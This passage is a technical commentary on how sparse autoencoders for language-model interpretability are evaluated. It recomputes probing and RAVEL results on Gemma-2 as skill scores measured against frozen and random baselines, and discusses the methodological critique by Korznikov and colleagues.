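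The raw scores also don't show what an uninformative explanation would score. Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing. An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it fails completely on the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. The table shows skill scores for one kind of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2, calculated from the raw scores with 0.5 as the reference score.

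| Metric | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| RAVEL | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The frozen decoder's raw RAVEL score of 0.55 is three quarters of the trained autoencoder's 0.72, but its skill score is only a quarter as high. On a later layer of Gemma-2 and on Llama-3, the trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The references scored close to them there because editing facts with any of the autoencoders worked little better than making no edit.

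The results for single-latent probing support Korznikov and colleagues more strongly. Some of the 73,728 latents will match a concept by chance, and the frozen decoder's score of 0.692 shows how well such matches can do. Relative to that score, the trained autoencoder has a skill of only (0.721 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.09. The raw gap of 0.029 is also below the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for a single run of this metric.

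The soft-frozen decoder's RAVEL score is harder to interpret because training can still change this reference substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, since random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to almost all others. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction. This rules out close alignment by luck, but the decoder could still have learned a substantial amount. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the raw RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

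Their significance tests, based on three seeds, also qualify the claim of a match. Trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Some of those comparisons use poor ways of drawing the random parts. With only the recommended way for each reference, the counts are 11 of 18 on probing and 10 of 18 on RAVEL. Six of the eight RAVEL comparisons without a significant difference involve the soft-frozen decoder.

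Explained variance separated the trained autoencoders from the references every time, but an autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the directions that make up the activations. In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the most frequently active ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

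One could object that concepts may be spread over groups of latents, so that tests of single latents miss what training adds to an autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the trained autoencoders' lead over the best reference stays between 3% and 8% even with five latents. But this lead is larger as a share of the remaining error. With five latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2, the trained autoencoder has an error of 15.1%, compared with 20.3% for the frozen decoder. That is a skill of 0.26, up from 0.09 with one latent, which gives the objection some support.

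Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticises how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves. They recommend training all three references with the same data and settings as any new design, and reporting the gap on each metric separately instead of a single pass or fail.
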